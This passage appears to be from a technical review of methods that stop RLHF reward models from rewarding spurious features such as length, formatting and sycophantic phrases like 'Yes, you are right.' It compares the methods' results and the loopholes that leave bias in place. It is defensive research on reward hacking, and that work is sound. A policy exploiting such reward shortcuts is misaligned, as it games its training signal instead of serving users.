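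For sycophancy, the researchers planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the chosen response of 80% of pairs and in the rejected response of the other 20%. All 50 of the policy's responses contained the phrase on 92.7% of test prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The theory predicts this order because the label determined where the phrase went, as in the dataset where the writer starts from the label, and an ideal score would average 0.8 on responses with the phrase and 0.2 on the rest. The experiment is weaker evidence about sycophancy itself, because the user in the prompt template always suggests the correct answer. The phrase is therefore true, and the policy never has to choose between agreement and accuracy.

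The concept experiments used product and film reviews. Wang and colleagues filtered each dataset so that every positive review mentioned one concept, such as food, and measured how far the concept's presence shifted the policy's verdict towards positive or negative. The table averages results over the three concepts in each dataset, ignoring the direction of the shift. Accuracy is for reviews that mention the concept.

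| Reviews | Measure | Ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| | Accuracy | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| IMDB | Bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| | Accuracy | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Amazon | Bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| | Accuracy | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |

Bias fell in every dataset, and it fell most with the conditional penalty, but that penalty also lowered accuracy on IMDB by 16 points. The theory doesn't explain this loss, because each review comes with both its right and its wrong verdict, so a concept is equally common among chosen and rejected responses, and an ideal score meets both conditions. The 28-point gain on Yelp is large for a correction of this kind, and differences in how well PPO training went may account for part of it.

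To reduce discrimination, Wang and colleagues took 35,567 examples that mention demographic terms from the dataset of Bai and colleagues and sorted them into 60 bins by age, gender and race. They tested the policy on yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether someone should get priority for a kidney transplant, and estimated how much age, gender and race affected its answers. The average effect was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But with the conditional penalty, the effect of gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264 when only a person's name hinted at it. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, impose the invariance on the policy instead, training it on pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender.

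### Matching distributions is not invariance

The matching conditions follow from invariance, but invariance doesn't follow from them. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to the answers to two prompts:

| Prompt | Length of answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words | 1 |
| A | 200 words | 2 |
| B | 300 words | 1 |
| B | 400 words | 2 |

With two bins divided at 250 words, each bin contains one score of 1 and one score of 2, so the penalty is zero. Yet on both prompts the longer answer scores a full point more, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to write longer answers. Finer bins would catch this case, but the model can also avoid the penalty by lowering all its scores on prompts that attract long answers, while still rewarding length within each prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss allows this because it depends only on score differences within a prompt. Policy training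 also compares answers to the same prompt, so the remaining preference would still push the policy toward longer answers.

Testing whether the reward for a single response is invariant to style requires an edited copy of that response. Liu and colleagues use such copies to compute the sensitivity score in DynaCF. A penalty on distributions needs no edited copies, but it can't test invariance for individual responses.

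The opposite failure is to remove a difference that should be there. The derivation assumes that whatever Z doesn't influence is independent of Z. That is doubtful for length, because a careful, capable writer may make an answer both better and longer. In the two-feature example, suppose quality and length have a covariance of 0.5 across individual responses. A score equal to quality then has a correlation of 0.5 with length, so it incurs the unconditional penalty. A linear model can bring that correlation to zero only by giving length a negative weight half the size of its weight on quality. This is the same overcorrection that length balancing produced, and it lowers the score's correlation with true quality from 1 to 0.87.

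Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, make the related objection that MMD matching is too restrictive and can collapse the scores of responses that really do differ. Their own method, DIR, limits the information about the bias in the model's internal representation. Part of their objection is mistaken, because Wang and colleagues match bins of the spurious feature, not chosen responses to rejected ones as Li and colleagues describe. Matching chosen to rejected responses would work directly against the preference loss. The objection still holds where the bins differ in quality. How much this hurts in practice is unknown, because Li and colleagues left causal rewards out of their comparison for lack of public code.

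A developer must also choose the feature before training starts. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites this limit as a reason for a different approach.

### PRISM: several shortcuts at once

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, aim to correct several biases with one objective, which they call PRISM. Their theory treats each change of style as an action g from a mathematical group, a set of transformations that a user can combine and undo. Padding an answer would be one action, and trimming the padding would be its inverse. They then take an ordinary kernel κ, which measures how similar two responses are, and average it over every restyling of both:

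$$K(y_w, y_l) = \int\!\!\int \kappa(g\,y_w,\; g'\,y_l)\; d\mu(g)\, d\mu(g')$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and μ weights all the actions evenly. Because K averages over every restyling, restyling either response leaves it unchanged. Nobody can compute this integral for real text, but Ye, Zheng and Zhang prove that random features can approximate it.

The training code is much simpler than the theory. It restyles nothing. It measures each response's length, variety of vocabulary and tone, and asks GPT-4o to rate its sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. With $\Phi_j$ for the j-th of these measurements, the kernel becomes

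$$K_{\text{inv}} = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\Phi_j(y_w)-\Phi_j(y_l))^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ sum to 1, and $\omega_j$ sets how fast similarity falls off. The kernel is 1 when two responses match on every measurement and near 0 when they differ widely. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda_1 K_{\text{inv}}\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

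The kernel term requires a slightly larger lead for the chosen response when the two responses are alike in style, which shifts some of the training towards pairs where style can't explain the label. The shift is small, because Ye and colleagues never set $\lambda_1$ above 0.1, and at that value the kernel increases a pair's gradient by at most about 10%. The kernel also doesn't depend on the scores, so it can't penalise a model for using style. The last term does this by penalising the correlation between score and feature across a batch. Zero correlation is a weaker requirement than matching whole distributions, and it has the same loophole. In the example above, lowering both scores for prompt B by half a point makes the correlation between score and length exactly zero.

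On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8% with Llama-3 8B. An ordinary reward model with the same base averaged 84.7% across the four categories (99.4%, 65.1%, 87.8% and 86.4%), though the paper also gives this average as 83.6%. PRISM's results on RM-Bench are less favourable.

| Reward model (Llama 3.1 8B) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| URM | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% |
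| PRISM | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% |

PRISM has the best Normal score of the three, which suggests that it judges content better. But its Easy score is 43.7 points above its Hard score, compared with 42.4 for Skywork-Reward, which has no such correction. The two models had different training data, and Ye and colleagues give no RM-Bench accuracy for an ordinary model trained on PRISM's data, so PRISM's method may have narrowed a gap that would otherwise have been wider.

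Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's scores on RM-Bench have almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while an ordinary model's scores correlate strongly with length. Both findings can be true because PRISM does not measure Markdown, which varies in the Hard pairs, and because a correlation pooled over many prompts can be near zero even if the longer answer scores higher on every prompt.

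Ye and colleagues list helpfulness among the shortcuts, which penalises the reward model for agreeing with GPT-4o about which responses are helpful. This is a problem because helpfulness is close to the quality the model is supposed to learn from most preference data, though the low value of $\lambda_2$ may keep the penalty from doing much harm.

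## Can a second model absorb the bias during training?

Invariance penalties discourage a reward model from using style. A developer can also train a small bias-only model to account for the part of the labels that style explains. During training, the bias-only model and the main reward model both score each response, and the loss uses the sum of their scores. When length alone explains a label, the bias-only model can fit it, which leaves the main model little to learn from that pair. After training, the developer discards the bias-only model and uses only the main model.

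Researchers call this a product of experts because adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling them. They used it to debias text classifiers, including models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, before applying it to reward models.

### Why explained pairs teach the main model less

For one preference pair, let m be the main model's score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and let b be the bias-only model's gap. The loss is

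$$-\log\sigma(m+b)$$

A training step raises m with a strength of 1 − σ(m + b), compared with 1 − σ(m) in ordinary training. If the main model currently scores the chosen response higher by 0.5, these strengths are 1 − σ(0.5 + b) and 1 − σ(0.5) ≈ 0.38.

| Bias-only model | b | Combined probability of the label | Push on the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favours the chosen response | 2 | 92% | 0.08 |
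| Has no preference | 0 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Strongly favours the rejected response | −2 | 18% | 0.82 |

If the bias-only model has learned to favour length and people chose a much longer response, the main model learns about a fifth as much from the pair as usual. If they chose the shorter response, it learns more than twice as much as usual. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effects for classifiers. As with reweighting, this also gives more influence to labelling mistakes among the pairs where the shorter response won.

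*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) shows that multiplying the probabilities is justified when the biased features and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Length probably fails this condition, just as it probably fails the one behind the invariance penalties.

The earlier two-feature example shows what happens when the condition fails. An ordinary reward model there puts a weight of 0.067 on quality and 0.027 on length. Suppose the developer first trains a bias-only model that sees only length, as Clark and colleagues do with their known biases. Its weight on length is 0.060, because that weight also includes some of the effect of quality. The developer then freezes this model and trains the main model. The combined weight on length still has to be 0.027 to fit the labels, so the main model gives length a weight of −0.033. That is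 half the size of its weight on quality and has the opposite sign, the same overcorrection that length balancing produced.

### A small model beside a large one

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied the product of experts to length bias in reward models. The main model has 7 billion parameters, and the bias-only model is a 560-million-parameter version of BLOOMZ, an open language model. Nobody tells the bias-only model how long a response is. It reads the same text as the main model, so the researchers needed other ways to make it learn length and leave quality to the main model:

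- They made it small and gave it a higher learning rate, because earlier work suggested that small models with high learning rates pick up simpler patterns.
- They added random noise to its token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words. This disrupts the meaning of the text but not its length.

These choices matter more here than in the two-stage version because Shen and colleagues train both models together on the combined loss. That loss depends only on the sum of the two scores, so it doesn't determine which model should learn length. In the two-feature example, if both models start at zero and train by plain gradient descent, they divide the weight on length in proportion to their learning rates. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) also trains the two models together, but gives the bias-only model its own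 loss.

| How the bias-only model trains | What it can detect | Main model's weight on quality | Main model's weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias-only model | – | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| First, then frozen | Length | 0.067 | −0.033 |
| Together, same learning rate | Length | 0.067 | 0.013 |
| Together, three times the learning rate | Length | 0.067 | 0.007 |
| Together, three times the learning rate | Length and quality | 0.017 | 0.007 |

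Shen and colleagues say the higher rate is typically three times the main model's. But the rates they list are 0.000008 and 0.000005, a ratio of only 1.6, which would leave a weight of 0.010 on length in this example.

If the auxiliary model also learns quality, as in the last row, it takes the same share of both weights, so the main model still weights length 40% as heavily as quality, just as it would with no correction. The main model's scores become smaller but no less biased. A bias-only model that could detect both features and was trained first would leave the main model nothing to learn. Something close to this happened when Sanh and colleagues made their auxiliary model too large, and their main model fell to 28% accuracy on a three-way language inference task.

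Shen and colleagues' results suggest that their bias-only model did learn quality. In their test of the method's components, it reached about 66.6% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 67.5% for the main model. Always choosing the longer response would score only about 58% on a version of the same dataset. Across model sizes from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the bias-only model was never more than 0.9 points behind the main model.

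Length bias fell more in a reward model based on BLOOMZ, where the rank correlation between score and length dropped from 0.39 to 0.24, than in one based on LLaMA, where it dropped from 0.26 to 0.24. The BLOOMZ model's accuracy rose slightly, from 66.9% to 67.5%. Policies trained with PPO against the corrected models wrote shorter answers.

### ODIN: a separate output for length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the second language model with a second output. One network reads the response, and two linear layers, called heads, turn its internal state into a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum, as in a product of experts. A second loss term decides which head learns length:

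$$|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$$

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation across a training batch, calculated separately for chosen and rejected responses. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with token count and the length score increases linearly with it. A third term pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards a right angle. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both extra terms, so the developers fix the size of each weight vector. They discard the length head after training.

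This solves the problem of dividing the credit, because the length head has an explicit target. The length head can capture quality only to the extent that length predicts it. The heads share one network, so the method adds very little computation.

The developers trained the model on 22,065 pairs, starting from Vicuna-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Kendall's rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, and accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where the chosen response was longer and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where it was shorter.

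So even with almost no correlation between score and length, the quality head misranked most pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response. Some of this gap may be legitimate if longer answers in this dataset tend to be better. But the correlation term has the same weakness as PRISM's, so the quality head may still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

Zero correlation also doesn't rule out a nonlinear relationship between length and score. Suppose a quality head gives scores of 0, 1 and 0 to answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens. The correlation is zero, but a policy could still raise its score by aiming for 200 tokens whatever the question.

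### FiMi-RM: learning the shape of the bias

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* presents FiMi-RM, which learns the relationship between length and score before removing it. Training has three stages:

1. The developers train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and let it become biased.
2. They hold the reward model fixed and train a network of about 6,400 parameters to predict its scores from the number of tokens alone. The network converts the token count into 32 sine and cosine values, so it can fit a curve. Its loss rewards a high correlation between its predictions and the actual scores.
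3. They train the reward model again, with the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the fitted curve. Every eight steps, training switches between the reward model and the small network, so the curve keeps up as the bias changes.

Unlike a bias-only model in a product of experts, the small network isn't given the preference labels, and its output isn't part of the score in the preference loss. It can't learn to recognise a good answer because its only input is the answer's length.

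For a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted curve rose steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then was nearly flat, with a slight decline in places. A fixed penalty per token would therefore be too weak for short answers and too strong for long ones.

The table compares accuracy on 5,000 test pairs. The chosen response is the longer one in 58% of them. The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token from the ordinary model's score.

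| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, all pairs | Chosen longer | Rejected longer | Gemma 2 9B, all pairs | Chosen longer | Rejected longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

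FiMi-RM comes closest to equal accuracy on pairs where the longer answer won and pairs where the shorter one won, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. But equal accuracy isn't necessarily the right target. If longer answers are better on average and people judge quality with some noise, shorter answers win by mistake more often than longer ones. Even a perfect judge of quality would then agree with the labels less often on pairs where the shorter answer won, so the near-equality on Gemma may include some overcorrection. The Qwen model's Bradley-Terry loss rose from 0.530 to 0.566 in the third stage, which the developers attribute to the model no longer using length as a shortcut.

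It is also unclear how much the curve matters. The developers used each version of the Qwen reward model to pick the best of eight responses, then compared the picks with answers from the starting model. The length-adjusted win rate was 72.6% with the full method and 71.7% when a straight line replaced the small network. The ordinary reward model scored 68.3% or 69.3% (the paper gives both figures), so the straight line achieved about three quarters of the full method's gain. A polynomial did worse than no correction, at 67.1%.

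The method reduced training time by about a quarter. Each update to the small network takes about 0.6 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the reward model, and the developers kept the total number of steps the same. The reward model therefore received fewer updates than a reward model trained the ordinary way.

### Sparse factors instead of a second model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to separate the bias inside a single reward model, without naming it. They replace the final linear layer with 1,024 factors, none of which can be negative. Each response activates the factors to different degrees, θ, and a list of weights Φ, common to all responses, gives the value of each factor:

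$$r = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k$$

Suppose a response activates a "safe refusal" factor at 0.8 and a "list format" factor at 0.5, and the weights are 1.5 and 0.1. The score is 1.2 + 0.05 = 1.25. If the weight on list format is near zero, lists barely affect the score, even though the network still detects them.

Training is meant to produce such weights by making most factors inactive. The model learns a probability distribution for each activation and weight instead of a single value. Duan and colleagues add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss when these distributions depart from a starting distribution concentrated near zero. A factor stays active only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty.

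A sparse model may well keep relying on length, because length also improves predictions on the training data. The penalty is better suited to removing patterns that fit a few noisy labels than to removing a bias present throughout the dataset.

The results are consistent with this concern. Duan and colleagues trained models based on Gemma-2B on 40,000 pairs. On the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12, but accuracy did not improve similarly.

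| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4% | 61.7% | 33.6% | 64.5% |
| Sparse factors | 82.9% | 62.1% | 36.3% | 72.5% |

Accuracy rose on every split, but Easy gained more than Hard, so the gap between them widened from 42.8 to 46.6 points. The model improved overall but did not become less dependent on style. The correlation may be lower because the new model learned to give high scores to short, appropriate refusals. Its accuracy on RM-Bench's safety prompts rose by 11.4 points, far more than its average gain of 3.1.

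The factors also suggest that some style bias remains. Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe the factors with the largest weights. One of these factors, which they highlight for strengthening correct preferences, belongs to a group that GPT-5 described as step-by-step, list-style guidance.

The method seems more useful for learning from scarce or noisy data. With only 1,000 training pairs, it matched the RewardBench accuracy of an ordinary model trained on 20,000. The method adds 1.3% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter model.

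### Four assumptions about the bias

| Method | What absorbs or removes the bias | Assumption about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | A small language model that reads noisy text | A small, fast-learning model picks it up before quality |
| *ODIN* | A second linear head | It rises in a straight line with length |
| FiMi-RM | A 6,400-parameter network that sees only length | It follows one curve in length for all prompts |
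| Duan and colleagues | A penalty on active factors | It occupies factors that add little to the predictions |

The two methods that specify length in advance have a safeguard against absorbing quality, but they can correct only length bias. The other two could in principle correct biases that nobody has specified, but nothing in their training distinguishes a bias from a simple feature that really does indicate quality.

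ODIN and FiMi-RM also treat length in much the same way for every prompt, although people may want a long answer to a request for an essay and a short one to a sum. In ODIN, the length head would add a bonus for length on both prompts. The quality head can learn to recognise the sum and penalise length on it, which cancels the bonus, but the penalty remains after the developers discard the length head. Clark and colleagues saw a classifier compensate in this way in a synthetic test, and they addressed it by having the main model set the weight of the bias-only model's prediction for each example. None of these four methods does this.

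## Can the bias be removed from the model's internal representation?

Bias-only models and invariance penalties mostly act on the reward model's score. A developer can also try to remove the bias from the internal state that the final layer uses to compute that score. If the internal state holds no information about length, no final layer can reward length. But longer answers are often better, so removing information about length may also remove some information about quality.

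### What an information bottleneck keeps

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of comparisons. Without the lengths, the uncertainty about which response won is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). Knowing which response is longer lowers it to 0.673, so the mutual information between length and the label is 0.020. Unlike a correlation coefficient, mutual information also detects relationships that don't follow a straight line.

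An information bottleneck is a training objective that keeps the information in an input that predicts a label and discards the rest. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, applied it to reward models. If X is the text, Y the preference label and S the internal representation, training maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\,|\,Y)$$

The first term is the information the representation holds about the label. The second is the information it holds about the text beyond what the label accounts for, and β sets the compression strength.

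Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real text, so InfoRM replaces them with bounds. Any classifier that predicts Y from S gives a lower bound on the first term, which lets the Bradley-Terry loss stand in for it. For the second term, the network describes each response by a mean μ and a spread σ in each dimension, and training samples the representation s from that normal distribution. The information in s can't exceed the average KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between this distribution and a standard normal one. The loss for a preference pair is therefore

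$$-\log\sigma\big(g(s_{\text{chosen}})-g(s_{\text{rejected}})\big)+\beta\sum_{\text{both responses}}\text{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

where g is a small network that turns s into a score. In one dimension, the KL term equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A dimension with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 for every response is pure noise and costs nothing. If the mean is 1 for some responses and −1 for others, with a spread of 0.5, the cost is 0.82 per response. Training keeps such a dimension only if it improves the predictions enough to offset that cost.

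*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) kept this loss, added a regulariser for policy training, and compared the reward model with an ordinary one on four base models.

| Base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Held-out helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.9% → 68.7% | 62.1% → 63.3% | 73.6% → 73.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9% → 71.2% | 61.1% → 61.5% | 73.4% → 73.6% |
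| Mistral 7B | 70.0% → 72.1% | 61.8% → 62.2% | 73.7% → 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% → 78.5% | 65.6% → 66.2% | 74.7% → 74.4% |

The bottleneck improved judgement on unfamiliar data but made little difference on familiar data. The gains on RM-Bench are small, and because the figures average Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, they don't show whether the model depends less on style.

### Why compression can keep a bias

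A bottleneck discards information that doesn't help predict the label. Length does help, so training favors keeping it, as with Duan and colleagues' sparse factors. In the two-feature example, the best single number for predicting the label is the ordinary reward model's score, which weights length 40% as heavily as quality. Stronger compression adds noise to that score without changing the ratio.

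Li and colleagues make the same objection to InfoRM, arguing that compression isn't guaranteed to remove the biased attribute because InfoRM's objective doesn't refer to it.

### Training against a classifier

Adversarial removal targets a specified attribute, such as which response in a pair is longer. The developer trains a small classifier to predict the attribute from the reward model's internal state, while training the reward model to rank preference pairs and to make the classifier fail. Developers often train both in the same step with gradient reversal. A layer passes the internal state to the classifier unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the update that improves the classifier also pushes the reward model to make the attribute harder to predict.

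If the classifier ends up guessing, it is tempting to conclude that the attribute has gone. But when a developer then freezes the network and trains a new classifier on its internal state, the new one can often still recover the attribute. This can happen in two ways:

- **The original classifier was too simple.** Suppose the longer response is the chosen one exactly when two numbers in the internal state have the same sign. Either number alone says nothing, so a linear classifier guesses, while a two-layer network can be right every time.
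- **The original classifier was out of date.** The network can defeat a classifier by reversing how it encodes length, so that the classifier becomes confidently wrong. All the information is still there, and a new classifier would learn the reversed code.

A weak classifier is less of a problem for reward models than for most networks, because a reward model's final layer is usually linear. If a cut-off on the score gap revealed which response was longer, that cut-off would itself be a linear classifier, so a well-trained linear classifier would also detect the length difference. An outdated classifier is still a problem, because the developer could mistake its failure to detect length for evidence that the bias is gone.

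### DIR: naming the bias and limiting its information

DIR, the method of Li and colleagues, also sets a classifier against the reward model, but derives its loss from mutual information. For a named bias attribute b, the objective is to maximise

$$I(\text{predicted preference};\ \text{text}) - \lambda\, I(\text{predicted preference};\ b)$$

Lowering the Bradley-Terry loss raises the Barber-Agakov lower bound on the mutual information in the first term, so this half of the objective is ordinary reward-model training.

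The second term needs an upper bound, because training has to push it down. The final layer computes the preference from the internal states, so the preference can't hold more information about b than those states do. Li and colleagues then estimate the information in the states with the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB). If q is the classifier's predicted probability and $h_i$ is the internal representation of pair i, the estimate is

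$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \Big[\log q(b_i\,|\,h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j\,|\,h_i)\Big]$$

The first part uses each pair's own attribute, and the second averages over the attributes of all B pairs in the batch. If the classifier learns something from $h_i$, it does better on the pair's own attribute than on a random one, and the estimate is positive. The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times this estimate. (The paper prints the estimate with a minus sign, which would encourage the network to keep the information, so this is presumably a misprint.)

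The table shows the estimate for an attribute that splits the pairs evenly, with a classifier that gives its answer a probability of 90% unless it is guessing.

| Classifier | CLUB estimate | Actual information |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 90% of pairs | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Guessing, because the states hold nothing about b | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong on 90% of pairs, because the network has reversed its code | −0.88 | 0.37 |

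The last row is again the case of an out-of-date classifier. CLUB is an upper bound only while the classifier is close to the best possible one, so for each batch, DIR trains the classifier on the current internal states before updating the reward model. The classifier's learning rate is 500 times the reward model's, which should help it keep up with changes in those states.

Li and colleagues found it too hard to predict a response's exact token count from the internal state, so they use relative attributes. For length, b records only whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. The classifier is a two-layer network that takes the difference between the two responses' internal states as input.

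A reward model could satisfy the distribution-matching penalties by shifting all its scores on a prompt. This doesn't work under DIR, because the shift cancels in the difference.

However, the yes-or-no attribute, like ODIN's correlation term, can miss a preference for answers of medium length, because under such a preference the score gap needn't show which response is longer.

When length and quality are correlated, complete removal would also penalise long answers, the same overcorrection that length balancing and the invariance penalties can produce. The constant λ controls how close training comes to complete removal. When Li and colleagues raised it from 1 to 10, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 64.4% on RM-Bench Hard but fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on Easy.

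### How much bias DIR removed

To test length bias, Li and colleagues trained on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs in which chosen responses were shorter on average than rejected ones. The ordinary reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.53 with length on RM-Bench, which DIR reduced to 0.47. RM-Bench presents right and wrong answers in the same three styles, so a model that scored only correctness would show almost no correlation. Most of the correlation therefore remained with DIR. The measurement may understate the improvement, because it pools all prompts and DIR only constrains differences within a prompt.

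To test for sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to one response in 20%, 40% or 80% of the training pairs, and varied how often the response with the phrase was the chosen one. At test time they added the phrase to rejected responses. The table shows accuracy when 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase.

| Response with the phrase in training | Test pairs | Ordinary | InfoRM | DIR |
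|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in 70% of cases | Without the phrase | 86.4% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| | Phrase in the rejected response | 79.7% | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Chosen in 30% of cases | Without the phrase | 82.3% | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| | Phrase in the rejected response | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.2% |

A reward model that ignored the phrase would be equally accurate with and without it. In the top half, the ordinary model lost 6.7 points of accuracy when the phrase appeared, and DIR lost 1.0. In the bottom half, accuracy rose when the phrase appeared, because the models had learned to penalise it. DIR gained 4.2 points there and InfoRM gained 2.4, so DIR was still using the phrase.

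Across the nine settings that Li and colleagues tried, the average difference between the two kinds of test pair was 3.5 points for the ordinary model, 3.0 for DIR and 1.7 for InfoRM. Differences of a point or two may be noise. DIR had the highest overall accuracy in eight of the nine settings but was not clearly less sensitive to the phrase. InfoRM's result is surprising, since the phrase predicted the label in most settings and its objective gives no reason to discard the phrase.

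The format experiment gave the clearest reduction. Li and colleagues took about 71,600 ordinary preference pairs and added false examples that favored a response in bold or list form over its plain equivalent. The false examples made up only about 2% of the data, yet the ordinary model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%, where 50% means no preference. Deleting the false examples reduced the bias about as much (49.0% and 52.5%), but a developer has to find them first.

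DIR can target several attributes, using one classifier for each. Li and colleagues combined length and sycophancy on data where 40% of pairs contained the phrase, usually in the chosen response. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.48 to 0.42 when they targeted length alone, and to 0.44 when they targeted both. On pairs with the phrase in the rejected response, accuracy rose from 82.6% to 88.6% when they targeted sycophancy alone, but only to 84.4% when they targeted both, so adding the length target removed more than two thirds of the gain. The loss was much smaller when 80% of pairs contained the phrase. Training with DIR took about a third longer than ordinary training and used almost the same amount of memory.

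### Splitting the representation into two parts

Yang and colleagues avoid naming the bias. Their method, CausalRM, maps the internal state to two sets of numbers: 128 "causal" factors, meant to hold what determines the reward, and 512 "non-causal" factors, meant to hold everything else, such as length and tone. A linear layer computes the reward from the causal factors alone. The loss adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

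- a compression penalty on the causal factors, as in InfoRM
- the same penalty on the non-causal factors
- a reconstruction term, which requires the two sets together to reproduce the original internal state
- an adversarial term, in which a second linear layer tries to predict the preference from the non-causal factors, and gradient reversal trains the network to defeat it.

The adversary in DIR is trained to detect the bias in the part of the representation that the reward uses, while the adversary here is trained to detect the preference in the part that the reward ignores. This prevents information about quality from leaking into the non-causal factors, but it doesn't directly prevent length from entering the causal ones.

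In principle, the adversarial objective could even make the bias worse. If length predicts the label, the adversary can use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal factors. The reconstruction term requires the network to keep length somewhere, so it would have to go into the causal factors. Only the compression penalty opposes this, and it may not remove a bias that predicts the label.

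Yang and colleagues' experiments don't show this failure. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in Bai and colleagues' dataset. At test time they added it to 30% of each.

| Reward model | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| One compressed set of factors, as in InfoRM | 66.8% | 57.3% |
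| CausalRM without the adversary | 67.3% | 57.2% |
| CausalRM without compression penalties | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 61.2% |

On familiar data, the ordinary model lost 11.4 points, InfoRM lost 4.0 and CausalRM lost 1.7, each compared with the same kind of model trained and tested without the phrase. Splitting the representation helped very little without the adversary, which added three to four points. The adversary may help by moving more of the information about quality into the factors that the reward uses. The compression penalties mattered far more, since CausalRM did worse than random guessing without them.

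To test for length bias, the researchers grouped correct solutions to maths problems by length and compared the groups' average scores. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.13 for CausalRM without the adversary, 0.09 for the distribution-matching penalty, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.14 for the InfoRM-style model. The ordinary model penalised long solutions on this test, the opposite of the usual bias. Like the correlation tests, this one pools different prompts, so it can miss a length preference among answers to the same prompt.

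CausalRM was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary model on preference data without planted phrases. On new datasets, average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.6% in maths and from 59.7% to 62.3% in dialogue. Training took 6.5 hours instead of 6.2.

Two further results bear on whether the factors labelled causal really are causal. When the researchers changed only the final answer of a maths solution, CausalRM's score changed more, and more consistently, than the other models' scores. They also prove that the method can recover the reward-relevant factors, up to a reversible transformation, if the data meet certain conditions on variability, invariance and sufficiency. Those conditions are hard to check on an ordinary preference dataset because they concern unobserved factors.

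## How are language-model judges trained to ignore order, references and wording?

Most of the reward models described so far read one response and return a number. A generative judge is a language model that reads the prompt with two responses, or with one response and a reference answer, and writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. Developers use judges to evaluate other models and to label preference pairs, and some use a judge's verdicts as the reward when training a policy.

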